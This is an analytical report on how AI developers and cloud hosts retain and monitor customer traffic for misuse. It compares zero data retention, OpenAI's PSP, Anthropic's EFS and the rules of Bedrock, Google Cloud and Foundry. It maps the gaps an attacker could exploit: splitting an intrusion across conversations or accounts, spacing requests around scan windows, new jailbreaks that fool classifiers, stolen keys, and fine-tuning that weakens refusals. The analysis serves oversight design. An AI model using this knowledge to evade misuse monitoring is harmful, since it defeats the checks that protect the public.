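Real-time classifiers run on Fable whether or not a customer has ZDR, and the more they stop, the less remains for other monitoring to catch. One could therefore argue that the June rule was never necessary. According to Forrester, Fable 5's safeguards can block a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send it to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions and that its tests found no universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across the board.

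Stored text matters more for detecting some threats than others. The table below compares what different records could show about four kinds of misuse. The entries are inferences from how the methods work, not measured results.

| Misuse | Live screening alone | Metadata and stored classifier results | Stored text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N jailbreaking | Stops many attempts but may let one through | Could show a burst of suspicious requests | Shows variations on one forbidden prompt |
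| Use of a stolen key | Misses requests that look ordinary | Could show unusual hours, volumes or locations | Shows a change in what the account asks for |
| An intrusion split across conversations | Misses it if each question looks innocent | Probably shows little | Can show the sequence of steps |
| A new jailbreak that fools the classifier | Misses it | Probably shows little | Lets the host rescan old traffic with a better classifier |

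For the first two, ZDR still leaves Anthropic with metadata that can help. In the distillation case, metadata helped it link accounts and name the companies behind them. Metadata might also reveal a stolen key if the thief uses it while the bank's staff are asleep. But a careful thief could imitate the bank's usual pattern, and then the text might be the only thing that looked different.

The other two are harder to answer without stored text. Keeping the classifier's scores doesn't help with Houze's example, where both scores are probably low. A new jailbreak succeeds because the classifier doesn't recognize it, so its score may be low too. If Anthropic learns of the method two weeks later and has kept the text, it can find out who else had already used it, whereas under ZDR it can only block future attempts.

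Live screening also depends on stored text. Under its 2024 plans, Anthropic would use findings from its slower, more detailed monitoring to update the live classifiers. A bank with ZDR can therefore benefit from what Anthropic learns from other customers' conversations. This works as long as enough other customers let Anthropic keep their text, which may be why the warning in the February goal was about giving ZDR to everyone, not about ZDR itself.

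A live classifier can also fail to run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, on platforms where contractors help train Anthropic's models. The gap lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is. If a host keeps the text, it can still screen some of it later.

Neither the June policy page nor the September announcement gives the number of attacks that live screening missed but retained records exposed. The nearest evidence is in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which reviewed cyber operations from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them had used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, which the retention rule doesn't cover. Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos, although its wider review did include the distillation case.

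Anthropic gives Fable's live safeguards much of the credit for this result. ZDR is unlikely to explain why Anthropic found nothing, because retention was in force on every surface for most of Fable's time on the market up to that point. But that was less than three months, and the live safeguards and the retention rule started on the same day, so the result can't show which of them made the difference. It does show that attackers were getting useful help from models that eligible customers could still use with ZDR.

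OpenAI's position supports Anthropic on the narrow technical point that screening each conversation separately would miss something, since Houze's example makes the same case. But OpenAI kept offering ZDR, so the companies disagreed about whether to accept that gap while they built an alternative. Both had an alternative to promote, but OpenAI had little to gain from pointing out a weakness in the arrangement it was selling.

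Live screening alone doesn't answer the security argument, though nobody outside the companies can tell how large the remaining risk is. When Anthropic announced the September exemption, it called separate analysis of each interaction "not sufficient", yet the exemption provides little else for the customers who receive it. Limiting the exemption to internal applications makes it safer, since members of the public aren't sending requests through the customer's key. This limit does much less to protect against a stolen key, because approved enterprises are the customers whose credentials a thief would want.

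### What banks, hospitals and law firms owe their clients

For a regulated business, a promise not to misuse data is weaker than a guarantee that nobody else has it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* illustrates the difference with The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. No privacy policy could have given them the same protection once the logs existed. A thief who broke into the host's systems would also find none of their data.

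Retention also creates work up front. Businesses that Anthropic consulted said that letting another company hold sensitive data meant notifying all their customers, updating contracts and meeting internal rules on storage and auditing. For hospitals and others covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, Anthropic's HIPAA agreement allows Covered Models only in certain configurations.

A company that refuses to use Fable may still have its data retained through its suppliers. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to a model of this class overnight. If the bank's document software vendor did so, text from the bank's files could be kept in a 30-day log under an agreement the bank never signed.

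The harder objection is to human review. Reviewing a flag often means reading the conversation, which in a law firm may be protected by lawyer-client privilege. Anthropic's customers also mentioned non-public information and drug-safety reports. Their own staff have the training and clearance to read such material, but an Anthropic reviewer ordinarily doesn't. The controls Anthropic introduced in June, such as a small group of approved reviewers and a record of every access, limit how many outsiders might read it, but the reviewers are still outsiders. By January 2027, Anthropic aims to build a system that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement. This could reduce the problem, but the system will start with possible cyber attacks on only some of its products.

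These duties don't necessarily conflict with keeping the text. According to Help Net Security, customers objected to who did the reviewing, not to review itself. Eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks worked with Anthropic on the conditions for using its best models. Scott DePasquale, who runs the group, said they had defined who holds the data and the encryption keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look. These conditions all concern control over the records, and a bank could meet them while keeping every prompt for 30 days.

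## Safety monitoring on records the customer holds

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) both use software to look for patterns across many requests while the customer keeps the text. OpenAI built PSP to add this monitoring to ZDR, and Anthropic built EFS to make its 30-day retention rule acceptable to customers who had objected to it. The two designs differ mainly in who acts after the software finds something.

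### A flag under PSP

Suppose a bank has ZDR with PSP, and an employee asks an internal assistant Houze's two questions, the one about a software weakness on Monday and the one about remote access on Thursday. A live classifier scores Monday's question, the model answers, and the exchange is saved in storage that the bank controls. OpenAI requires customers to set up this storage before they can use this version of PSP. Thursday's exchange is saved there too. PSP's automated systems can then read the two exchanges together and raise an alert if they detect the steps of an intrusion.

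The bank gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to enforce its rules, but its staff can't open the conversations. The bank can look them up in its own storage. If the employee was testing the bank's defences with permission, the bank can appeal and choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI may therefore have to decide whether to suspend a customer while knowing less than the customer does. An authorised tester and an intruder could easily produce signals with the same category and severity. The announcement doesn't specify which penalties OpenAI can impose based on a signal alone, or whether the customer gets time to reply first. It also doesn't explain how PSP identifies related exchanges, which is hard when thousands of people share one API key.

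In a second version, OpenAI stores the text on its own servers. The August announcement described this as an option still in development, with encryption keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. The version now in OpenAI's developer documentation, Private Retention with PSP, is less voluntary, because OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for ZDR and then keep that customer's content in encrypted logs. The documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys. If only the customer could decrypt the logs, the exception for human review that the law requires would be hard to use.

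These logs may also be incomplete. For its Decisions API, which follows the same Private Retention policy as the Responses API, OpenAI may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated review. Neither of Houze's questions would probably be flagged on its own, so each would be logged only if it fell in the sample. If OpenAI sampled a random one in ten requests, both questions would be logged about once in a hundred cases. OpenAI doesn't give the real rate, but sampling would give this version much lower coverage than an ordinary 30-day log.

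### A flag under EFS

Under EFS, the same two exchanges go to the bank's own cloud storage, encrypted with the bank's keys, and must stay there for 30 days. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that temporary copies are promptly deleted after the transfer.

Who runs the analysis can depend on where the bank bought Claude. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays within its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that the cloud service would run Anthropic's software to do "occasional 15-minute scans" of the stored data.

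That phrase could mean that a scan takes 15 minutes and covers the whole month, or that it covers only 15 minutes of traffic. The first kind of scan can connect Monday's question to Thursday's, but the second can do so only if the software carries something over from earlier scans. In September, Anthropic described the analysis as covering a "rolling window" of traffic. Help Net Security pointed out at the time that the company hadn't given the window's length, which determines how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection.

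When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, a report that includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The bank's security team can collect the report from its own storage or through an API, and feed it into the system that gathers the bank's other security alerts. The team uses the IDs to find and read the transcripts, then reports back to Anthropic.

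In its September announcement, Anthropic wrote that flags would go directly to the customer, whose people would "take it from there", suggesting that Anthropic would learn little. By November, the company was describing something closer to PSP. Turow said that Anthropic would also get an alert, without access to the related data, and Abdullahi describes what it receives as monitoring metadata. Neither lists the contents, so it's unclear whether Anthropic sees the same category and status as the customer.

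In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert, as reported in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). With EFS, Anthropic has largely adopted OpenAI's arrangement.

The remaining difference is over enforcement. OpenAI says it can act on its signal, while Turow said the customer can decide how to respond to an alert. Anthropic can presumably still suspend an account under its general terms, but its announcement and the reports on the beta don't cover what it would do if a customer ignored a serious alert.

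EFS customers can choose customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review separately, so a company that uses EFS may not hold its own records. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but a customer that stores its own records pays its cloud provider to store and move them. Turow expected that cost to be "immaterial" next to what customers already spend on cloud storage.

### What holding the keys achieves

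A customer that holds the encryption keys can keep the developer's staff from reading its records, but the monitoring software still has to read them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* says that in both schemes, software that OpenAI or Anthropic wrote has to decrypt the text, wherever it is stored.

An older OpenAI product for customer-managed keys shows how this can work. OpenAI generates the keys that encrypt the data, and the customer's master key encrypts those keys. OpenAI never sees the master key, but its systems need permission to encrypt and decrypt with it through the customer's key service. PSP may be built differently, but it would need some equivalent permission.

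A customer that controls such a permission can normally withdraw it. This protects the customer if the developer oversteps, but it would also let the customer switch off the monitoring. To prevent that, the developer would have to stop serving the model whenever its software lost access to the records. Neither company's announcement mentions such a rule.

The customer also loses one benefit of ordinary ZDR, because a stored copy now exists in its own account. According to the same DeepLearning.AI comparison, neither company had addressed by early September whether a court could obtain that copy in a lawsuit against the AI company.

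### Stolen keys, insiders and split campaigns

Both schemes should work best against a stolen credential. If a thief uses the bank's key, the requests are stored with the bank's normal ones, where software can look for a change in behaviour. Anthropic says EFS looks for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. OpenAI doesn't mention them in its announcement, although PSP might catch what the thief does with the key. The alert goes to the bank, which has a strong reason to act as the victim and can ask its own staff whether they made the requests. In the earlier case, an attacker used a key for about three weeks, long enough for even a weekly scan to run several times.

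A thief who got the key by breaking into the bank's systems may also have enough access to the bank's cloud account to delete the stored conversations, and perhaps the Safety Cases too. An alert sent to the developer would survive, which is a good reason to send one. Neither announcement describes a check that the customer's records are complete.

How well this monitoring works against a malicious insider depends on the insider's job. If an ordinary employee in, say, the mortgage department asks how to avoid security tools, the bank is better placed than Anthropic or OpenAI to judge the request, because it knows who the person is and what their work requires. Anthropic notes that enterprises have long monitored their own staff for this kind of risk.

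If the insider belongs to the security team, though, they might review the alert themselves. They could close the case as an authorised test and tell Anthropic so, and Anthropic would have no text to check the explanation against. OpenAI would have the same problem, and it didn't specify in its announcement how much weight it would give the customer's explanation when deciding on enforcement. If OpenAI suspended access on the signal alone, PSP would protect somewhat better against a dishonest reviewer, but there would be more wrongful suspensions.

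OpenAI can also move a specific customer from ZDR to Safety Retention, which includes human review of flagged content, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risk. It must notify the customer in writing first. An honest bank could respond by cooperating, but a customer that is itself running the attack could stop or move elsewhere before anyone reviews its content.

A campaign spread over several customers is the hardest of the three to detect. Suppose an attacker steals keys from the bank, a hospital and a retailer, and uses each one for a different harmless-looking part of an intrusion. Each customer's storage holds records of only one part, so software could analyse the bank's records perfectly and still find nothing wrong. If no part raises an alert, the developer has no signals to compare across customers either.

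In their announcements, OpenAI says it wants to catch bad actors who "coordinate across accounts", and Anthropic argues that catching misuse requires correlating data across time and accounts. But "accounts" could mean several accounts at one customer, whose records are kept together. Neither announcement describes comparing the content of one customer's records with another's, and customers might well refuse to allow it. Bedrock and Google Cloud add another obstacle, because two different companies run the safeguards.

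It might be possible to compare something less revealing than the text, such as a numerical summary of each task. Gogia observed that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some record. The announcements don't mention a shared record of this kind, so metadata may be all that links the customers. Metadata was enough for Anthropic to trace the distillation accounts, but those accounts left clues such as shared payment methods. Three stolen keys would each carry the billing details of a real, unrelated company, so payment details wouldn't link them.

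The example Anthropic uses to promote EFS doesn't settle this. The example, from the company's September threat report, is an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The targets may not have been Claude customers. If the attacker worked from one account, that account's records could have shown the pattern. But every cyber operation in the report used models outside the retention rule that EFS now implements, so the rule wouldn't have required anyone to keep those records.

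The table below compares each level of monitoring with ordinary ZDR for a customer that stores its own records and buys directly from the developer. The entries are based on the published designs, not on tests.

| Level | Ordinary ZDR | ZDR with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage metadata | Developer keeps it | Same | Same |
| Live screening | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retained-data monitoring within an account | No | Yes, by software | Yes, by software |
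| Correlation across one customer's accounts | Mostly metadata | Probably | Probably |
| Correlation across customers | Mostly metadata | Metadata and alerts; no comparison of text described | Metadata and alerts; no comparison of text described |
| Human investigation | Developer has no text to read | Customer; OpenAI only if the customer shares text | Customer |

### How far the rollouts have got

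PSP began with a small group of testers. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that they included Microsoft and Databricks. OpenAI had promised to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that the rollout began that month. The white paper also exists, since OpenAI's documentation refers customers to one of its appendices, but the documentation doesn't give its publication date.

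EFS entered public beta on 23 November, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes it as a public beta, but it is open only to eligible customers. They can use it through Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come. None of these sources gives the number of organisations using either scheme, so the share of traffic the schemes cover is unknown.

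Consumers can't use PSP. For businesses, OpenAI is testing a more private system called Private Inference, which was in closed alpha in late November. It runs the model in isolated hardware so that prompts and replies stay hidden from OpenAI even during processing. Live screening would presumably require the classifiers to run inside that hardware too.

### What an outsider could check

Customers can check some of the custody claims themselves. They can see whether records arrive in their storage, who has permission to read them and, if their cloud provider logs key use, when the monitoring software decrypts them. They can't easily confirm that the developer has deleted its temporary copies. Outsiders can check even less. In early September, DeepLearning.AI's comparison found that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the specific criteria it uses to judge activity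 unsafe.

In the talk abstract *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the head of OpenAI's Private Stack team, proposes tools that could provide better technical evidence, including confidential computing and remote attestation. With remote attestation, hardware produces a signed statement of which code it is running, so a customer can compare that code with what was promised. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved difficulties. Each update changes the code, and someone must check that the new version still does only what the customer agreed to.

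Even a perfect check of this kind would show only which program reads the data, not how often the program catches an attack. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and neither do the reports on the EFS beta. The customer endorsements that Anthropic published in September are mostly about custody. Wells Fargo's security chief, for instance, praised the scheme for keeping the bank's logs under its own keys. His praise is good evidence that banks will accept the scheme, but he spoke before its general rollout and gave no results.

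A customer could produce such evidence with the developer's permission. Its security team could split simulated intrusions over several days, mix them with ordinary work, and count how many trigger an alert and how many alerts are false. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe may have run similar tests during private testing, but the reports on the beta include no results from them.

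## Models sold through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

When a cloud company offers another developer's model, it may take over all of the monitoring, some of it or almost none. Much depends on which company operates the model, and that isn't always the company that bills the customer. A bank that uses Claude through a cloud can have separate contracts with the cloud company and Anthropic. One company may store the bank's conversations while another can cut off its access.

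The table below gives the default rules in November 2026, taken from AWS's *Data retention* and *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring rules, Microsoft's data policy for models it hosts itself, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. All three clouds also run automated classifiers or filters on at least some of their traffic.

| Service | Text kept for abuse monitoring | Who may read it | Does the developer get it? | Ways to opt out |
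|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock: Claude Opus 4.8 | None | No one | No | Not needed |
| Bedrock: OpenAI models, except open-weight ones | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | Automated systems | No | ZDR for eligible customers |
| Bedrock: Claude Fable | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS staff | No | ZDR for customers eligible for EFS |
| Google Cloud: most Google models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google staff | Google is the developer | Automatic under a Master Agreement |
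| Google Cloud: "Frontier" Google models | Prompts and replies, up to 30 days | Google staff, but only for customers on online terms | Google is the developer | A Master Agreement rules out human review, not logging |
| Google Cloud: "Advanced AI" from other developers | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google staff | Yes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Google | ZDR if the developer approves |
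| Foundry: OpenAI models | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft staff | No | Modified abuse monitoring |
| Foundry: Claude | Whatever Anthropic retains, including flagged content | Anthropic staff | Yes, as the operator | ZDR, with limits for Covered Models |

An OpenAI model could therefore have all its traffic stored on Google Cloud, only flagged traffic on Bedrock, and a sample on Microsoft's platform.

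### Amazon Bedrock

Until Fable 5 arrived, nobody at AWS could read what customers sent through Bedrock. An early-June version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes classifiers that label prompts and replies with a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS looked for recurring violations in these labels without storing the text. It could also share classifier metrics with model developers, so Anthropic might have learned how often something was flagged but not what anyone had asked. The November version doesn't mention these metrics, and it's unclear whether developers still get them.

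AWS now stores text for some models. It keeps all text for Fable, but for OpenAI's models it keeps only the text a classifier flags, which would probably include neither of Houze's questions.

AWS's abuse-detection rules limit human review of Fable traffic to flagged traffic, but its retention rules allow review of any request. In practice, AWS probably reviews mostly flagged traffic, since reading ordinary requests at random would take a lot of staff. On every Bedrock model, AWS may also store and review images that its systems flag as apparent child sexual abuse material.

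Customers choose a retention mode for each project, or for their whole account in a region. If the bank sets the mode to "none" and an employee tries to use Fable, AWS blocks the request. The bank can allow storage for one project and forbid it everywhere else. Even in a project that allows storage, AWS won't store traffic for models that don't need it, such as Opus 4.8.

A customer that wants to use Fable without having its traffic stored needs approval for zero data retention (ZDR). AWS gives this approval for one account and one model at a time, in coordination with the model's developer. For Claude, the customer has to be eligible for EFS. AWS listed 31 December 2026 as the end of this exemption, after which it will again retain all Fable traffic for up to 30 days.

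If AWS suspects abuse, it emails the address on the account to ask what the customer is doing. If an attacker opened the account, this email warns them that AWS is suspicious. AWS can suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer breaks the rules or doesn't reply.

### Where Fable 5 data went on AWS

AWS now says it doesn't share customers' content with model developers. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported the opposite for two models. That report was accurate when it appeared, but AWS's statement describes a later period.

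In its launch post for Fable 5 on 9 June, AWS told customers that they had to choose a mode called provider_data_share, and that once they did, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The requirement applied to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability, but not to Opus 4.8 or any earlier Claude model.

Three days later, according to InfoQ, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke all users' access to both models, citing a US export control directive. This shows that a developer can get its model withdrawn from a cloud, though the cloud company has to do it. Stopping a single abusive customer would be harder, because Anthropic may not know that the customer exists.

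By September, AWS had changed its terms for the models. When it launched Fable 5.1, it required a mode called aws_review. In this mode, the text stays inside AWS's own systems and Amazon staff do any human review. The same mode now applies to Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The old mode still exists, but choosing it no longer causes any sharing.

AWS's current statement therefore covers every model on Bedrock, including the one that caused the June reports. But the statement describes what happens "today", so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic received any text during those first three days. By late July, Anthropic was telling customers that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS.

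The June arrangement also made it easy for a bank's security tools to miss an employee switching on data sharing, because Bedrock logged changes to the retention setting under a different source from its usual activity. InfoQ quotes Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, complaining that AWS had publicised the new capability but not the control for blocking it.

### Google's three sets of rules

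Google offers models through its Agent Platform, which it called Vertex AI in 2025. For most of its own models, classifiers look for suspicious activity, and Google may store the prompts concerned for up to 90 days. Authorised employees can read them, ask the customer for an explanation and suspend access if the abuse is severe or continues. (These rules are separate from the 55-day rule for the Gemini API.)

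Google stores prompts this way only for customers on its standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, presumably mostly larger organisations, are exempt by default. The classifiers still run on their traffic, but if one flags a prompt, Google has no stored copy to examine.

In September 2025, Google also exempted anyone who paid by invoice from prompt logging. Its rules no longer include that exemption, so a company that pays by invoice but uses the online terms is now subject to logging. In 2025, Google could store logged prompts for up to 30 days. In August 2026, Google Cloud still offered a form for requesting an exemption, but by late November it had removed the form from this part of its rules.

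Google has a second set of rules for what it calls Google Frontier Models, which so far include only a version of Gemini 4 Argon labelled "Cyber Permissive". Google may store the model's prompts and replies for up to 30 days, inside the customer's own environment, even for customers with a Master Agreement. Software breaks the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that a computer can compare. This should work well for spotting near-copies, such as hundreds of variations on one jailbreak prompt, but it would be much less useful for Houze's questions, which have few words in common.

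The third set covers powerful models from other developers, which Google designates as "Advanced AI". Google Cloud lists all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Some recent Opus and Sonnet models count only when a customer uses them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work.

Before a project can use any of these models, someone with authority must accept Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* for it. The addendum lets Google store prompts and replies outside the customer's account for up to 30 days and review them with software or, if necessary, people. It overrides the customer's earlier choices, so a bank with a Master Agreement could use ordinary Gemini models without prompt logging but still have every Fable conversation stored. The bank can avoid this only if the developer offers zero data retention (ZDR) for that model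 and approves the project.

Google doesn't use customer-managed keys to encrypt the logs under any of the three sets, so the bank couldn't block Google's access to the logs by withdrawing a key.

These categories don't clearly cover ordinary use of partner models such as Opus 5.5, which aren't Google's own and count as Advanced AI only if the customer is in the cybersecurity programme. Google doesn't give a separate storage rule for them, so it's hard to tell whether anyone keeps suspicious prompts.

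It's also uncertain what data Anthropic receives. Google Cloud tells customers that to enable Fable 5 they must turn on sharing of prompts and replies with Anthropic, and it attributes this requirement to Anthropic's terms. Yet in July Anthropic told customers that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. These statements could both be true if Anthropic analyses the data without taking a copy. Google does say that developers run automated tools on the logs, a detail it added after August. But Google's setup instructions are more recent and more specific than Anthropic's statement, so customers should assume that Anthropic can get the prompts and replies. Google names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the sharing requirement, not the later versions.

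Google Cloud sells Claude in "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed" forms. The rules above apply to the first. The second gives customers Anthropic's own platform, with Google handling sign-in and billing, much like Claude Platform on AWS, so Anthropic's access may be wider still. Two banks could both use "Claude on Google Cloud" but have different companies monitoring them.

### OpenAI and Claude on Microsoft Foundry

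Microsoft Foundry, the model platform on Microsoft's Azure cloud, handles OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in nearly opposite ways. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models itself, and OpenAI doesn't get the prompts or replies, so OpenAI can't monitor this traffic. Someone OpenAI has banned could presumably keep using its models on Azure unless Microsoft detects them separately.

Filters check each prompt and reply as the model runs. If a second system finds signs of repeated abuse, Microsoft may select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for review. An AI model normally reviews the sample without storing it. If a person needs to review it, Microsoft stores the sample, and an authorised employee looks up individual requests by ID after a manager approves access. Microsoft keeps each customer's stored material logically separate, which protects customers from one another but probably also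 makes it harder for a reviewer to notice that two customers are working on parts of the same attack.

Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes the storage and human review of prompts and replies. Microsoft may still have AI models check them as they pass through. If the checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

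Once Microsoft has turned storage off, a property called ContentLogging appears in the customer's Azure settings with the value "false". Customers can therefore confirm the setting themselves, which is more than many ZDR customers can check, but they still have to trust that Microsoft's systems follow it.

When Microsoft sells access to Claude, it provides the endpoint and bills the customer. Anthropic operates the models and is the data processor, the company that handles the customer's data under data protection law. Microsoft may give Anthropic the customer's contact details and usage volume, so Anthropic may know more about these customers than a model developer might expect to when selling through a cloud.

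Customers can choose between two hosting options for some Claude models. Under "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's infrastructure and stores any retained text there, including flagged content for Anthropic staff to review. Anthropic keeps classifier scores, identifiers and usage data on its own systems. Under "Hosted on Anthropic", the only option for Fable and Mythos, the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure.

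This arrangement makes monitoring easier for Anthropic but has put off some customers. In July, InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quoted a practitioner who said a large Dutch bank didn't allow Claude through Foundry, partly because the processing could happen outside Europe. In the same article, the technologist Gregor Beuster expected some German companies to dislike having Anthropic as the operator, and said OpenAI's models on Azure were much easier to get approved.

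Zero data retention (ZDR) is available for Claude on Foundry. Verdict reports that under this setting, Anthropic keeps no prompts or replies after each call. The setting covers a whole Azure subscription. In July, Anthropic told ZDR customers who wanted a Covered Model to create a separate subscription for it.

### An attacker with three accounts

Suppose an attacker plans to break into a retailer's network and opens three accounts under different names and payment cards. On Monday, they ask Opus 4.8 on Bedrock about a weakness in the retailer's software. On Wednesday, they ask Fable 5 on Google Cloud about remote access. On Friday, they use Anthropic's API to ask Opus 4.8 what security tools can detect. As in Houze's example, each question looks innocent and no classifier flags it.

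| Company | Monday, on Bedrock | Wednesday, on Google Cloud | Friday, on Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Account and usage records, no text | Nothing | Nothing |
| Google | Nothing | Account records, and the text for up to 30 days | Nothing |
| Anthropic | At most, classifier metrics | The text, if Google shares it | Account records, and the text for up to 30 days |

Anthropic trained the model that gave all three answers and is in the best position to see the plan, but it can't get Monday's question, and AWS can't supply it because it never stored the text. Anthropic may have the other two questions, but it would still need a reason to connect an account on Google Cloud with one on its own API.

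If the attacker used Fable on Bedrock as well, AWS would keep Monday's question for up to 30 days. Each part of the plan would then be stored somewhere, but Anthropic wouldn't receive the part AWS kept.

Suspending one account wouldn't stop the attacker either. If Google became suspicious on Wednesday and closed the attacker's account, the accounts at AWS and Anthropic would keep working unless Google warned those companies. Google's addendum may limit what it can share, because Google may review the text only to ensure safe and compliant use "in relation to the Relevant Project", meaning the customer's own Google Cloud project. Google might be able to share an IP address or a card number more easily than a conversation.

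Companies do share this kind of information, and reports from industry partners helped Anthropic trace the distillation campaigns. But those campaigns involved thousands of accounts and left a pattern that several companies could notice independently, whereas three accounts that each asked one question would leave almost no pattern.

The companies are more likely to find the connection after the break-in. If the retailer discovers the break-in within a couple of weeks and recovers an IP address that the attacker used for all three accounts, each company can search its records for that address. Google and Anthropic could then find the text of the questions the attacker sent them, while AWS could find only the account. After a month, none of the three would normally have the text.

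If the attacker had used Claude on Foundry instead of Bedrock, without ZDR, Anthropic could have stored Monday's question itself, because it operates that service. Anthropic might then have had access to all three questions, even though the attacker still used two clouds and Anthropic's own API.

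## Fine-tuned models and traffic exempt from safeguards

Some customers train their own version of a model, and some people get a version with certain safeguards switched off. In these cases, the usual monitoring may catch less or not run at all.

### What a host can check

Suppose the bank wants its assistant to answer questions the way its best advisers do. It uploads several thousand example questions with ideal answers to the host's fine-tuning service. The host's software adjusts the model's parameters, or a small set of added ones, so that its answers come closer to the examples, and saves the result as a private model for the bank. The bank doesn't get the weights, so every request still goes through the host's servers, unlike requests to an open-weight model that someone alters on their own computer.

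The host can scan the training file before training starts. Afterward, it can ask the new model harmful questions and compare its refusals with the original model's. It can also screen the bank's live traffic as usual, and store that traffic if the contract allows.

Scanning the training file can miss problems because harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary instruction-following data, and the share of harmful test requests it answered rose from about 5% to more than 30%. Testing the finished model should catch a change that large, but the tests cover only the questions the host thought to ask. The host also has to repeat them each time the bank retrains the model.

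OpenAI and Microsoft have both described checks of this kind. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it said it passed training data through its moderation software and a checker based on GPT-4. A year later, it said it also ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and monitored their use. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation for OpenAI models on Azure, training failed if the training file contained harmful content above a set severity, and Microsoft wouldn't deploy the finished model if it gave too many harmful replies in simulated conversations.

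Amazon Web Services (AWS) promised not to share customers' training data with a model's developer, and Google promised not to train its own models on customers' data without permission. If the bank fine-tuned another company's model on Bedrock, AWS could not share the training file with the developer under this promise. All these commitments date from 2023 to 2025, and the companies may have changed them since.

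### Why the original monitoring may fit less well

A host usually relies on the model to refuse most harmful requests and on a classifier to catch some of the rest. Suppose the original model refuses 95 of every 100 harmful requests and the classifier blocks 60% of the replies to the other five, so two harmful answers get through. If a fine-tuned version refuses only 70, the same classifier lets through 12 of the 30 harmful replies. That is six times as many, even though the classifier's coverage and detection rate haven't changed.

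Refusals can also be a useful signal. An account that gets 50 refusals in an hour stands out, and the host can look at what its user was trying to do. If the fine-tuned model answers those requests, the host no longer gets that signal.

Fine-tuning can also cause false alarms. If the bank's fraud team trains a model to explain scams, its replies will contain many phishing messages and stolen card numbers. A classifier with thresholds set on general traffic might flag them constantly. The host could raise the threshold for this one customer, but then a real criminal using the bank's key would be harder to detect. Monitoring based on changes in a customer's behaviour would also need time to establish a baseline for the new model.

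These are reasons to expect weaker monitoring, but the effect probably varies a lot between fine-tuned models. A model trained only to write in the bank's house style may behave almost exactly like the original.

### Exemptions for vetted users

Developers sometimes relax safeguards on purpose. A vaccine researcher may need answers that a biology classifier would block, and a company's security tester may need working attack code. Anthropic gives some users access to models whose output its real-time classifiers don't restrict.

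Users exempt from blocking can still be monitored. A classifier can score their requests and record the scores without blocking anything, and the host can store the text for someone to read later. It might make sense to keep more records on exempt users than on ordinary ones, because their requests face fewer safeguards.

Google Cloud's rules work roughly this way, with stricter logging for the "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon and for some Claude models when customers use them in Anthropic's programme for verified cybersecurity work.

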